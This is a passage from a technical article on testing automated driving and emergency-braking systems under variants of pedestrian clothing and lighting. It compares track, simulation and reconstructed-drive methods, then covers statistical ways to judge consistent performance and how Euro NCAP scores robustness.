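where *r* is reflectance and *E* illuminance, for the target (t) and the background (b). Suppose a pedestrian is 20 metres from the car, in front of a hedge that is 60 metres from the car and reflects 10% of the light. The car uses the low beams from the earlier example, and any street lighting falls equally on the pedestrian and the hedge. For clothes in the bright part of the beam, the contrast is:

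| Light | Dark clothes (5%) | Pale clothes (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight | −0.5 | +5 |
| Street lighting of 19 lux, low beams | 0.0 | +11 |
| No street lighting, low beams | +3.5 | +53 |

The dark clothes look darker than the hedge by day and brighter than it on the unlit road. On the lit street, they match it almost exactly, but only for a moment. From 40 metres the clothes are darker than the hedge (−0.4), and from 10 metres they are clearly brighter (+1.6). At 50 km/h, the pedestrian would blend into the hedge about 1.4 seconds before impact. A pale garment stays brighter than the hedge throughout.

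More street lighting can therefore reduce contrast while also reducing image noise. In the IIHS tests, both the Honda and the Mazda slowed more for black clothes at 20 lux than on the unlit road, so the benefits of extra light probably outweighed any loss of contrast there. The balance could differ against another background.

The appearance of reflective strips depends even more on the kind of light, because they shine brightly only under headlamps. Their height also matters, because strips near the ankles are in the bright part of a low beam, below its cut-off, while those on a vest are often above it. This would fit ADAC's suspicion that strips close to the ground cause the trouble, though nobody has confirmed it for a particular car.

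If testers run ten outfits by day but only the standard outfit at night, they never test reflective strips under headlamps in the dark. More night runs with the standard outfit would not reveal a problem with the strips. Euro NCAP lists appearance and illumination as separate robustness layers, and a manufacturer could have good data on each but none on the two together. The smallest test that can reveal the interaction has four conditions: standard clothes by day, reflective clothes by day, standard clothes at night and reflective clothes at night. If changing clothes makes little difference by day but a large one at night, testers can vary the street lighting and the headlamp beam separately to find out which matters.

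## Running the variants on a track, in simulation and in altered recordings

Testers can run variants on a track, in simulation or by altering recordings of real drives. Each method gives the vehicle's software different inputs and runs different parts of it, so a change of clothing that causes a failure in one may have no effect in another:

| Method | What enters the system | What runs | What comes out |
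|---|---|---|---|
| Track test | Real light, radar echoes and lidar echoes | The whole vehicle | Real braking |
| Object-list simulation | Positions, speeds and types of road users | Prediction and decision | Simulated braking |
| Sensor simulation | Computed images and echoes | Perception, prediction and decision | Simulated braking |
| Altered recording | Real sensor data with changes | Usually perception only | Detections |
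| Re-rendered drive | New sensor data based on a recording | Perception, prediction and decision | Simulated braking |

### On the track

A track test uses the real fabric, headlamps and camera, so nobody has to model them. But time limits the number of runs. At five minutes each, the 600 combinations of speed, outfit, body form and light from the earlier example would take 50 hours, or 250 hours with five runs of each, and the night runs can only happen after dark.

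Schnelle and colleagues tested Waymo's ADS with a hidden child at five car speeds and a hidden cyclist at three, but with cyclists in plain view only at 60 km/h. They also ran a few of the tests in low light, saw no difference from daylight and gave these runs low priority. They plausibly attribute the lack of difference mainly to lidar, but a few runs with standard dummies can't rule out that the system does worse when people wear other clothes.

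Track tests take more work when the ADS relies on a detailed map. Changing the test speed can require a new version of the map and covering the speed signs. Schnelle and colleagues warn that a map made specially for a test could distort the result, even if nobody intends to cheat.

### Simulation from a list of objects

The simplest simulators do not simulate the sensors. At each moment, the driving software receives a list with entries such as "pedestrian, 20 metres ahead, 3 metres to the right, moving left at 5 km/h". It predicts the pedestrian's path and decides whether to brake, and the simulator calculates how the car moves. This is a quick and reasonable way to test different walking speeds, provided perception would work equally well at each speed.

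A simulation that gives the driving software each road user's position, speed and type cannot test the effect of clothing or light, because the vehicle's perception system never runs. If testers run all 30 combinations of six outfits and five lighting conditions, the software receives the same input each time and all 30 results are identical. Those results are not evidence that the vehicle responds consistently to different clothing and light.

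Manufacturers can submit simulations of this kind to Euro NCAP to predict how their cars will perform in its AEB tests. *Safe Driving & Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025) allows them to assume "perfect perception", in which every object in the sensors' idealised field of view is treated as existing with 100% certainty. The virtual pedestrian must have the same dimensions as the test dummy but does not have to wear the same clothes.

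Object lists can still help testers study clothing indirectly. Testers could delay the pedestrian's appearance on the list by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 seconds to find out how much delay the vehicle can tolerate. They would then need track tests to find out whether a dark coat causes a delay that long.

Some driving software has no object list, because a single neural network turns camera images into a planned path. *FlowSim* (Wu, Marcos-Ramiro and colleagues, 2026) also simulates these "end-to-end" systems without images. It predicts the network's internal representation of each new scene from the previous representation and a symbolic description of the new scene. The later parts of the network then run as usual. Each step takes only 0.04 to 0.06 seconds. A pedestrian's coat could affect the result only if the description included it and the program had learned how the real network responds to it.

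### Simulation of the sensors

A sensor simulator computes what the camera, lidar and radar would record, and the perception software processes the result. Clothing and light can cause a missed detection, but only through effects the simulator includes.

For example, if the simulator treats every surface as matt, reflective strips look like grey bands under headlamps. The glare that may have confused the Honda and the Mazda in the IIHS tests would not appear, and the simulated car might brake normally. If the simulator stores only one visible colour for each fabric, it cannot distinguish two black coats that differ only in near infrared. Testers need to know which properties of each material the simulator uses, as well as what the picture looks like.

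### Altering recorded images

Testers can change a real recording instead of computing a whole scene. For example, they can darken it, add fog or recolour a coat. They then run the perception software on both versions and compare the detections. The street, the pedestrian and the camera noise are real, and testers can process thousands of pictures quickly.

In a simple replay, however, the recorded car keeps approaching the pedestrian even if the software brakes. This is an open-loop test. In a closed-loop test, each action affects what the sensors record next. Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026), in *CriticalScenes*, trained two end-to-end systems on dangerous situations built from ordinary recorded drives. One of them, UniAD, became much better at predicting safe paths in open-loop tests but only slightly better in closed-loop driving.

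Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, found 38 types of image change in the research literature and tested 32 of them at up to five strengths. They set the maximum strength by increasing each change until they could no longer understand the scene, then going back one step.

The tests covered two neural networks. SegFormer, which labels every pixel of an image as road, vehicle and so on, ran on computer-generated street scenes. DAVE-2, which steers and controls the throttle, ran in closed loop on ten roads in each of two simple simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. Neither test involved braking for pedestrians.

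For SegFormer, the score is the area where the predicted and correct labels agree, divided by the area that either of them covers, so 1 is perfect. For DAVE-2, it is the share of 50 drives (ten roads at five strengths) that the car completed:

| Change to the images | SegFormer score | DAVE-2, Udacity | DAVE-2, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Brightness | 0.66 | 92% | 96% |
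| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| Greyscale | 0.66 | 66% | 88% |
| False colours | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Scattered bright and dark pixels | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |

The scattered pixels damaged SegFormer's labels more than almost any other change but hardly affected DAVE-2's driving. Some of that difference may come from the networks themselves. The changes that mattered most also differed between the two simulators, even though both used the DAVE-2 design. A tester who relied on only one simulator could easily draw the wrong conclusion about contrast or colour.

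Lambertenghi and colleagues also retrained both networks on altered images and tested them in simulated weather that was not in the training data. SegFormer's score in rain rose from 0.39 to 0.65, and DAVE-2's success rate in a moonlit setting rose from 21% to 78%. They report that DAVE-2's success rate in the darkest setting rose from 5% to 85%, but the 5% should be about 50%, because they list only seven failures on 15 roads before retraining.

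Brightness may have mattered so little partly because a darkened picture is a poor imitation of night. Darkening multiplies the luminance of the target and the background by the same factor *k*, which cancels out of the contrast:

*C* = (*kT* − *kB*) / *kB* = (*T* − *B*) / *B*.

In the earlier example of a dark coat in front of a hedge, the contrast was −0.5 by day and +3.5 under low beams on an unlit road. Darkening a daytime picture would leave the contrast at −0.5. It would also leave the noise at about 1%, although a real picture of a lit street might have 6%. Testers can add noise easily, but to add headlamp light they need to know the distance to every surface.

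Recolouring clothes can also make the data from a vehicle's different sensors inconsistent. If testers turn a pale jacket black in the camera image but leave the lidar data alone, the software still receives the pale jacket's lidar echo. They have to change both the image and the lidar data to match the same real fabric.

### Rebuilding a recorded drive

Three-dimensional reconstruction provides the missing distances. A common method, Gaussian splatting, represents a street as many small, soft-edged coloured blobs. Software adjusts the blobs until the views it renders match the recorded pictures, and can then render the street from new positions. This makes closed-loop tests possible, because the software can update the view when the car brakes.

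Testers can also edit the scene. In *Real2Sim* (2026), each object is a cluster of blobs with its own position and rotation. The researchers moved one car into another lane, turned a second by 15 degrees, and placed a copy of it two car lengths ahead. *SIMSplat* (2025) lets users edit pedestrians and vehicles with written commands, such as removing everybody who is crossing.

Changing a pedestrian's speed is harder than moving a car. If testers only increase the speed at which a recorded pedestrian moves forward, from 5 km/h to 8, the legs keep swinging at the old rate. *Controllable and Photorealistic Pedestrian Risky Motion Generation for End-to-End Driving Safety Evaluation* (2026) adds pedestrians with controllable movements to reconstructed streets, so testers are not limited to the movements in the recording.

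*DrivingGaussian++* (2025) can change a scene's appearance by editing surface textures and adding weather. *SpectralSplat* (2026) separates a scene's shape from its appearance, so a street recorded by day can be made to look as if it were sunset. Because it describes the light, colour cast and weather with one set of numbers for the whole scene, it suits changes in daylight better than headlamps, which light a nearby pedestrian far more strongly than the hedge behind.

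Rendering faults can look like driving faults. *RECAST* (2026) tested the same planning software several times and changed only how the simulator rendered another road user. The software planned four seconds ahead from the camera images, drove the first half-second of its plan and then received new images. The outcomes differed between tests. Before testing a new coat, testers should therefore re-render the drive with the original coat and check that the software reacts as it did to the real recording.

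Reconstruction can still improve on an ordinary simulator. In *Cam2Sim* (2026), a camera-based driving system behaved more like it did in real reference drives when it was shown reconstructed views instead of standard simulator graphics. The comparison used a single urban scenario.

Reconstruction fails when the simulated car moves too far from the recorded route, because the cameras did not record everything that would be visible from the new position. Generative models fill these gaps with plausible content. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes one that produces matching camera and lidar data. Engineers can change a scene from noon to night or from sun to fog with a written prompt, and one example contains a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume. Waymo gives no figures on how closely the data match real sensor readings, so the examples are better evidence of control over the scene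 than of accuracy.

Prompts are also imprecise. *A Data-Centric Approach to Pedestrian Attribute Recognition* (2025) uses them to create training pictures for software that recognises clothing and other attributes. One of its prompts is for dark tones such as black, grey and navy, but fabrics matching that description can reflect very different amounts of light. To produce a controlled variant, testers would have to specify the reflectance and check that the model had not also changed the pedestrian's pose or surroundings.

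### How Waymo combines the methods

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed public account from an ADS developer. The tests cover urgent situations in which another road user does something surprising. Waymo used them before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, and Waymo (2022) says it also uses them to assess new software releases.

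The scenarios come from crash databases, recordings of human driving, Waymo's own test drives and its engineers' knowledge of the system. Most begin on a track, where drivers, pedestrians or dummies act out the situation while a vehicle records it. Engineers can then change the other road users' positions or speeds to make a collision more likely, and run new software on the recorded data. They simulate all the sensor data when a scenario is too dangerous or impractical to stage. Software could run faster in simulation than on the road, so engineers delay each part by its 95th-percentile running time in real vehicles.

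The San Francisco and Phoenix set had over 13,000 scenarios, of which 48% involved a pedestrian or cyclist. Engineers varied speeds, accelerations and obstructions. They also added situations more common in dense cities, such as a person stepping out of a crowd or jumping from the back of a parked lorry. They made separate variants for scooter and skateboard riders, partly because these riders can turn suddenly.

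Waymo compares its ADS with NIEON, a computer model of an unimpaired human driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. The model's response time depends on how quickly the surprising event unfolds. In each scenario, Waymo tests the model braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and counts the best result. The ADS must do at least as well as NIEON on both collisions and serious-injury events in each of 35 groups of similar scenarios, and for all pedestrians and cyclists together. Kusano and colleagues report that the ADS met these criteria, but not how many collisions occurred.

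A reference driver helps when some variants are harder than others for any vehicle. If a faster child steps out so late that a collision is unavoidable, NIEON hits the child too, so the collision does not lower the ADS's score. The comparison is less useful for variants in clothing, because NIEON's response time, as Kusano and colleagues describe it, does not depend on what the pedestrian wears. A real driver would respond more slowly to a pedestrian in a dark coat at night.

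An ADS can also pass without performing consistently across variants. If NIEON collides in 20 of a group's 200 scenarios, an ADS that collides in 15 passes, even if the pedestrian wears dark clothes in all 15. Waymo sees no need to include many scenarios that NIEON easily avoids, yet a perception fault could make an ADS collide in one of those. Waymo relies on other tests to find such faults.

Kusano and colleagues did not test every possible appearance in these scenarios, because they estimate that doing so could make the set hundreds or thousands of times larger. They argue from separate tests of the perception system that the ADS would perform equally well with different versions of the same kind of object. That argument depends on how wide a range of clothing the perception tests cover, since reflective strips made two AEB systems fail to recognise an ordinary adult dummy. Lighting and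 weather are easier to vary across the whole set, and Waymo ran all the scenarios again with simulated light fog. The paper does not compare the results with those in clear weather.

Waymo also used real driving to find gaps in the set. It reviewed 419 simulated collisions, each based on a moment when a test driver had taken over from the ADS. The set did not cover 106 of them (25%), so engineers added new scenarios.

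*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) simulated conflicts from reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The ADS prevented 12 of 16 collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, while NIEON prevented 10 and reduced the risk by 84%. A difference of two collisions in 16 could easily be due to chance, and the study does not isolate the effect of clothing or light.

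Waymo has since introduced a new reference driver, ReD, which updates its expectations as a situation develops and chooses its own manoeuvre (*Introducing Waymo's New Reference Model for Human Collision Avoidance*, Waymo, 2026). It can also slow down before a conflict begins, which suits tests of an ADS that anticipates danger. ReD needs no manual annotation, so Waymo expects it could assess thousands of scenarios automatically.

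### Checking a simulation against physical runs

Waymo checks its simulator by running about 70 scenarios on a track with the same software. The track tests use soft pedestrian and cyclist dummies, so the ADS can continue even if it is about to hit one. The simulation must produce at least as many collisions as the track, and in most scenarios the simulated car must be level with or ahead of the real one at each moment. Both conditions make the simulation more likely to overstate risk than understate it. Waymo also ran the full simulated evaluation about ten times with unchanged software. In 95% of comparisons, the collision result for a group of scenarios changed by no more than 1.5% of the scenarios in that group, so random differences between runs should rarely hide a large effect.

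Euro NCAP has a more formal procedure for AEB. The manufacturer first compares its simulation with its own track tests, then predicts the result for each combination of car speed and impact location. Euro NCAP picks some combinations at random, runs them on a track and compares the measurements with the simulation. For crossing pedestrians and cyclists, the permitted differences are 0.25 seconds in the TTC at which AEB activates, 0.5 seconds in the TTC of the warning and 1 m/s (3.6 km/h) in impact speed. The acceleration curves must also reach a similarity score of at least 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match. The March 2025 version marks these limits as provisional. At least 75% of the track runs in each category of scenario must meet the limits, so one run may fail if Euro NCAP checks four.

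Before scoring the curves, Euro NCAP shifts them in time so that braking starts at the same moment in both. In the standard range of tests, a simulation that brakes too late still fails the separate limit on activation time. In the extended range, only the curve score applies, so a simulation could brake half a second late and still match.

Even close agreement on braking is little evidence that a simulation handles fabric or glare correctly. A simulation that assumes perfect perception includes neither. A sensor simulator includes both, but it can get a fabric wrong without changing the braking. The dark coat in the headlamp example reflects 5% of the light and becomes detectable from 29 metres. If the simulator wrongly gives it a reflectance of 10%, the detection distance rises to 41 metres. At 50 km/h, a car that starts braking 14 metres from the pedestrian would behave the same in both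 cases. At 80 km/h, the car needs 27.4 metres to stop, so it has less than 0.1 seconds to react with the real coat and 0.6 seconds with the simulated one. A simulator that matched the track perfectly at 50 km/h could therefore predict a stop at 80 km/h where the real car would hit the pedestrian.

To check the fabric, testers should photograph it with the vehicle's camera at several distances, under measured light, and compare the pixel values with the simulated ones. They should make the same comparison for lidar echoes and for pictures with headlamp glare. They can then compare the distances at which the software first detects the pedestrian.

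Finally, they can check whether the simulator reproduces the effect of a change. If a real car brakes for a dummy in black but not for the same dummy with reflective strips, the simulated car should do the same. Known failures are especially useful here, because a simulator that doesn't reproduce them is likely to miss similar failures that nobody has found on a track.

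## Deciding whether performance stayed similar

To decide whether performance stayed similar, testers need to measure more than whether a collision happened. A car might stop with metres to spare in the baseline but only centimetres to spare when the pedestrian wears a dark coat.

### What to measure

The invented results below are for a car with AEB that travels at 50 km/h and brakes as hard as in the earlier examples, so full braking must begin at a TTC of at least 0.77 seconds. "Time to spare" is the amount by which the car beats that limit:

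| Invented results | Baseline | Pale jacket | Dark coat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoided | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Impact speed | None | None | None |
| Distance at first stable detection | 38 m | 37 m | 21 m |
| TTC when full braking begins | 1.20 s | 1.18 s | 0.80 s |
| Time to spare | 0.43 s | 0.41 s | 0.03 s |
| Distance from the stopped car to the impact point | 6.0 m | 5.7 m | 0.4 m |

The first two rows are identical for all three runs, but the dark coat reduced the car's safety margin by more than 90%. If the car had started braking another tenth of a second later, it would have hit the pedestrian at 15 km/h.

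Whether the car avoids the collision is the most important result for the pedestrian, but the least informative about how performance changed. Impact speed adds detail only when there is a collision. Time to spare puts runs with and without a collision on one scale, because it becomes negative when the car brakes too late to stop. It has no value when the car never brakes, so testers should count those runs separately rather than drop them. If an ADS slows gently from a long way off, it may be unclear when braking begins, so the smallest gap during the run is a better measure.

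The distance at first stable detection is how far away the pedestrian is when the software begins reporting them without losing track again. A detector may find somebody in one image and miss them in the next, so the first detection alone can be misleading. This measure helps locate the cause of a late reaction, but outside testers usually cannot read it from the car.

Detection can also get worse without affecting braking. If the car brakes only once a pedestrian is within 0.6 metres of its path, it may brake at the same moment whether it detected the pedestrian from 38 metres away or 30. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite earlier research in which testing perception alone did not adequately reveal failures of the whole system. Testers therefore need at least one measure of perception and one of the outcome.

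### Repeating and pairing the runs

Two runs differ a little even when testers change nothing, because the car's speed, the dummy's timing and the brake temperature are never exactly the same. In the AAA tests, the TTC at which the Honda began braking varied by 0.05 seconds across its ten daytime runs, while the Toyota's varied by 0.23 seconds across 20 runs by day and night. If a coat on the dummy delayed braking by 0.1 seconds, testers would notice the delay in the Honda's daytime results but could easily miss it in the Toyota's.

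Simulators can also give different results for the same test. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeatedly ran a research ADS in the widely used CARLA simulator. The benchmark had 220 short routes with one hazard each, such as a pedestrian who emerges from between parked cars. In 43.6% of the scenarios, the result changed between runs of the same software. Collisions with other vehicles were among the results that changed most often.

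In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator without pedestrians, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios behaved this way, but the driving software was also different. One likely cause in CARLA is its game engine, which runs many calculations in parallel and does not always finish them in the same order. If a simulated car hits a pedestrian once after testers change the pedestrian's coat, they can't conclude that the coat caused the collision until they have repeated both the variant and the baseline.

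On a track, it is best to compare the baseline and the variant in pairs. If testers run every baseline in the morning and every variant in the afternoon, a change in light or temperature could look like an effect of the coat. If they alternate the two and subtract the results within each pair, such slow changes largely cancel out. They can also reverse the order in every second pair so that neither version always benefits from warmer brakes.

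Pairing also helps when results are pass or fail. Suppose a simulated car drives 100 scenarios with a pedestrian in standard clothes and fails five, then drives them again with the pedestrian in a dark coat and fails five. The success rate is 95% both times. If the car failed the same five scenarios, the coat probably made little difference. If it failed five different ones, the result changed in ten scenarios, and testers should repeat those ten to find out whether the coat or chance was responsible.

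### Setting a tolerance in advance

Since no two runs are identical, testers have to decide how large a difference still counts as similar. They should decide before they see the results, because afterwards they can always find a tolerance that the car meets. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) follows this order for the simulator itself. It defines an acceptable variation between repeated runs at a T-junction with pedestrians, then investigates what affects the variation.

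The tolerance should depend on the consequences for the pedestrian. At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.4 metres further during a delay of 0.1 seconds. The car in the invented example would still have about three quarters of its spare time left, so 0.1 seconds is a reasonable tolerance there. It would be too large for a car that had only 0.1 seconds to spare in the baseline.

The normal variation in a car's results is a poor basis for the tolerance, because an erratic car would then get a wider tolerance than a consistent one. Testers should also limit how much earlier the car may brake, since very early braking can mean more false activations. When a variant changes the target's speed, they should apply the tolerance to the best result achievable at that speed.

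### Finding no difference is not showing similarity

Suppose testers run five pairs of tests, each with one test in the standard clothes and one in a dark coat. The coat delays full braking by −0.04, 0.02, 0.06, 0.09 and 0.17 seconds (a negative delay means the car braked earlier). The average delay is 0.06 seconds. An ordinary significance test gives a p-value of 0.16, meaning that if the coat had no effect, chance would produce an average at least this far from zero about one time in six. The difference is not significant by the usual 5% standard.

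Reporting that the coat made no difference would be a mistake, because a test with only five noisy pairs can easily miss a delay that matters. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, warns that researchers often conclude an effect is absent merely because a test did not detect it.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. As Lakens (2016) explains, it starts from the assumption that there is an effect larger than the smallest one of interest, and the data have to rule that out. Medical researchers use this method to check that a cheaper drug works as well as an expensive one. Here, testers would have to rule out both a delay of 0.1 seconds or more and an advance of 0.1 seconds or more. They can do this at the 5% level by calculating the 90% confidence interval for the average delay,

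*d* ± *ts* / √*n*,

and checking that all of it lies between −0.1 and 0.1 seconds. In this formula, *d* is the average delay, *s* the standard deviation of the delays and *n* the number of pairs. The multiplier *t* comes from standard tables and is 2.13 for five pairs and 1.73 for 20. The interval is 90% and not 95% because each end corresponds to a separate test at the 5% level.

In the example, *s* is 0.078 seconds. If the testers continued to 20 pairs and found the same average and standard deviation, the results would be:

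| | 5 pairs | 20 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average delay | 0.06 s | 0.06 s |
| p-value of the ordinary test | 0.16 | 0.003 |
| 90% confidence interval | −0.01 to 0.13 s | 0.03 to 0.09 s |
| Significant difference? | No | Yes |
| Similar within 0.1 s? | Not shown | Yes |

With five pairs, the testers can't tell whether the coat has no effect or causes an unacceptable delay. With 20, they have good evidence that the coat delays braking, but by less than the tolerance. An ordinary test alone would have made the car look better after five pairs than after 20, even though the average delay was the same.

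Twenty pairs give more certainty but require 40 runs, which take more than three hours at five minutes each. Five pairs would be enough only if the average delay were within about 0.025 seconds of zero, or if the car's braking were more consistent. The calculation also assumes that the delays vary in a fairly regular way around their average. If a car brakes normally in four runs but does not brake at all in the fifth, an average delay cannot describe the problem.

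### Checking a relation between two runs

In many situations, nobody can say exactly when a car should brake, but testers can still say how two runs should compare. For example, changing the colour of a pedestrian's coat should not delay braking. Checking such a relation is called metamorphic testing, a method that comes from ordinary software testing.

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed the method for programs whose answers are hard to verify. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route through a network. If it reports a distance of 34 from point *c* to point *a* in a large network, a tester can't easily check that no shorter route exists. But if the network has no one-way links, the distance from *a* to *c* must also be 34. If the route passes through *b*, the distances from *c* to *b* and from *b* to *a* must add up to 34. If either check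 fails, the program has an error, even though the tester doesn't know the correct distance.

For a car, the first run might use standard clothes and the second a dark coat, with everything else the same. *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases for Autonomous Driving* (2024) gives a formula for results that should stay the same:

violation = |*t*₂ − *t*₁| − *φ*,

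where *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the two results and *φ* is the tolerance. A value above zero breaks the relation. The tolerance can also be a percentage of the first result. With 10%, a car that normally brakes at a TTC of 1.2 seconds may differ by 0.12 seconds, and one that normally brakes at 0.8 seconds by only 0.08. This makes sense for a car that already brakes late and has less time to spare.

A car can satisfy the relation and still perform badly, for example by braking 0.3 seconds too late in both runs. *MarMot* (2023), which applies such relations to vehicles while they drive, also cautions that satisfying one does not guarantee correct behaviour. Metamorphic tests therefore work best alongside a minimum standard for the baseline.

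*DeepTest* (2017) is an early driving study of this kind. It tested three neural networks that steered a car from camera images but did not brake. The researchers altered the images by changing the brightness or contrast, blurring them, or adding rain or fog, and expected the steering angle to stay about the same. Requiring an identical angle would have produced many false alarms, since a car can safely steer a little to either side. They instead allowed

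(*h* − *a*)² ≤ *λM*,

where *h* is the human driver's steering angle, *a* the network's angle for the altered image and *M* the network's average squared error on the original images. This loosened relation needs the human's angle, so it gives up part of the method's main advantage, which is that nobody has to know the right answer.

The number of reported errors depended heavily on *λ*. For simple changes such as brightness and blur, there were 23,391 errors with *λ* = 1, 330 with *λ* = 5 and only 3 with *λ* = 10. The researchers chose 5, which gave 6,339 errors when they included rain, fog and combined changes. They checked these by hand and judged 130, or 2%, to be false alarms in which the steering was safe. The share was 8% for the simple changes alone. They did not check the errors that a looser relation leaves out, so it is unclear whether 5 was the best choice. Nearly two thirds of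 the reported errors came from one network in fog, so the total is a poor guide to the other two networks.

False alarms can come from object-detection software, which may place an unchanged object a few centimetres from its earlier position. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025), which tests perception shared between vehicles, found exact equality too strict for this reason. The simulator can also cause false alarms. In *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of a research ADS in CARLA, looking for cases where one version broke a relation much more than the other. When they repeated 412 apparent cases three times and took the median, 53 (13%) disappeared.

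Repetition does not help when the relation is wrong. An ADS that slows down in fog is driving sensibly, even though it breaks the relation "fog should not change the car's speed". In *AutoMT*, Liang, Tan and colleagues (2025) used language models to derive relations from German and Californian traffic rules. For example, a car should slow down when testers add a red light at a junction. Language models can produce relations that the rules do not support, so the researchers generated several candidates for each rule and kept the one that matched it best. A relation also has to suit the scene, so one about slowing down in a school zone is useless for a recording of motorway driving. For a pedestrian crossing in front of the car, it is usually safer to apply a one-sided relation, under which the car may arrive more slowly in the variant but must not brake more than 0.1 seconds later.

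### The average, the spread and the worst variant

After testing many variants, testers usually want to summarise the results in a few numbers. The invented cars below each drove ten variants, and the table gives their impact speeds in km/h, with zero for a collision avoided:

| Car | Results in ten variants | Average | Standard deviation | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 in nine, 40 in one | 4 | 12 | 40 |
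| B | 8 in all ten | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| C | 40 in all ten | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| D | 0 in five, 40 in five | 20 | 20 | 40 |

Car A has the lowest average impact speed, yet it hits one pedestrian at 40 km/h, which is far more dangerous than ten impacts at 4 km/h. The average also depends on which variants the testers include. If they add 20 easy daylight variants in which car A avoids the pedestrian, its average falls to 1.3 km/h even though the car has not improved.

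The standard deviation measures consistency, but it can't distinguish car B from car C, so it is meaningful only when reported with the level of performance. A large standard deviation can also be harmless, as when a car stops 6 metres short of one pedestrian and 12 metres short of another.

The worst result reveals car A's weakness, but it makes A look no better than C or D. It also tends to get worse as testers add variants, partly because of chance. Suppose 20 outfits have no effect on braking times, which vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.08 seconds. With one run per outfit, the slowest will on average be about 0.15 seconds slower than the mean of all 20. A tester with a tolerance of 0.1 seconds would then wrongly conclude that the outfit in that run had slowed the braking. Testers can avoid this mistake by repeating the worst variant several times and judging it only by the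 new runs.

*Robustness testing of AI systems* (Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) applied a worst-variant rule to research software that recognises traffic signs. A picture counted as robust only if the software labelled it correctly after every change of a given kind. By this rule, 94.7% of the pictures were robust to shifting, 93.0% to resizing and 85.5% to both combined. At most 12.3% of the pictures can have failed at least one of the single tests, but 14.5% failed the combined test. At least 2.2% therefore passed both single tests and failed only when the changes were combined, which an average of the two single scores would not show.

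Berghoff and colleagues suggest plotting performance across the whole range of conditions instead of relying on one score. For a pedestrian scenario, a table of results for every outfit in every lighting condition serves the same purpose, showing whether car D's five collisions are scattered at random or all involve dark clothes at night.

### How much a few tests can prove

A short series of successes is weak evidence, because a system that fails in 20% of the variants on a list still has a 51% chance (0.8³) of passing three drawn at random. Euro NCAP's laboratories draw three standard-range combinations for each crossing scenario.

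The same reasoning gives an upper limit for the failure rate after a series without failures. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Random tests, no failures | Chance that a system failing 20% of variants passes them all | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
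|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 63% |
| 5 | 33% | 45% |
| 14 | 4% | 19% |
| 59 | 0.0002% | 5% |

After 59 tests without a failure, testers can claim with 95% confidence that the system fails in no more than about 5% of the variants on the list. If one test fails, they need 93 tests in total to make the same claim. To lower the bound to 1%, they need 299 tests without a failure. This many tests is realistic in simulation but slow to complete on a track, where 299 runs at five minutes each take about 25 hours.

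The 5% bound applies to the variants in the list. If one tenth of them involve reflective workwear, a system can meet the bound while failing in half of those cases. The share of real pedestrians it would miss depends on how often each variant occurs in traffic.

The calculation also requires independent random draws. If the system in the earlier example fails whenever the pedestrian wears reflective strips in one of the three darkest conditions, it fails in 60 of the 600 combinations of speed, outfit, body form and light, or 10%. In 59 random draws, it would almost certainly fail at least once. But a tester who picks 59 combinations by judgement, and happens to use reflective strips only by day, will see no failures and may claim an upper bound of 5%, half the true failure rate. Picking variants by hand is a good way to look for known weaknesses, but the successes don't support a statistical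 claim about the rest of the list.

Closely related runs provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Sixty runs might consist of 12 random variants with five repeats each. If a car that avoids the pedestrian once in a given variant nearly always does so again, the repeats add almost no information about other variants. The testers then effectively have 12 tests, and the upper bound is 22% instead of 5%. The same problem arises with 60 variants that have walking speeds between 5.0 and 5.5 km/h and the same coat and lamp. Repeated runs are the right way to measure the scatter within one variant, but only new random variants can lower the bound on the share of variants in which the car fails.

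## How safety ratings and regulations use scenario variants

Euro NCAP assessed more than 120 vehicles in 2025, too many to run 59 random tests of every scenario on each. Under its 2026 scheme, manufacturers predict how their cars will perform, laboratories check a small random sample on a track, and Euro NCAP accepts the manufacturers' evidence for much of the rest. This scheme and the US rule on pedestrian braking both cover automatic emergency braking (AEB) in ordinary cars. UN and EU regulators have separate rules for automated driving systems (ADS).

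### How Euro NCAP awards the points

A scenario's standard range is its basic set of car speeds and impact locations, and the extended range adds more difficult ones. The robustness layers are added to the standard tests. According to Palao and colleagues, the standard range accounts for roughly 80% of the score, and the extended range and robustness layers for roughly 10% each.

For the adult who walks out from the nearside, Euro NCAP awards up to 1.25 points:

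| Part | Day | Night | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard range | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Extended range | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| Robustness layers | – | – | 0.125 |

Before testing, the manufacturer predicts a colour for every combination of car speed and impact location. In the standard range, green earns full credit, yellow 75%, orange 50%, brown 25% and red nothing. The manufacturer can support its predictions with simulation or state them without evidence, which Euro NCAP calls a "self-claim".

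Ten robustness layers apply to the nearside adult, and each carries the same weight. If the manufacturer claims six of them and Euro NCAP accepts all six, the car earns

0.125 / 10 × 6 = 0.075 points.

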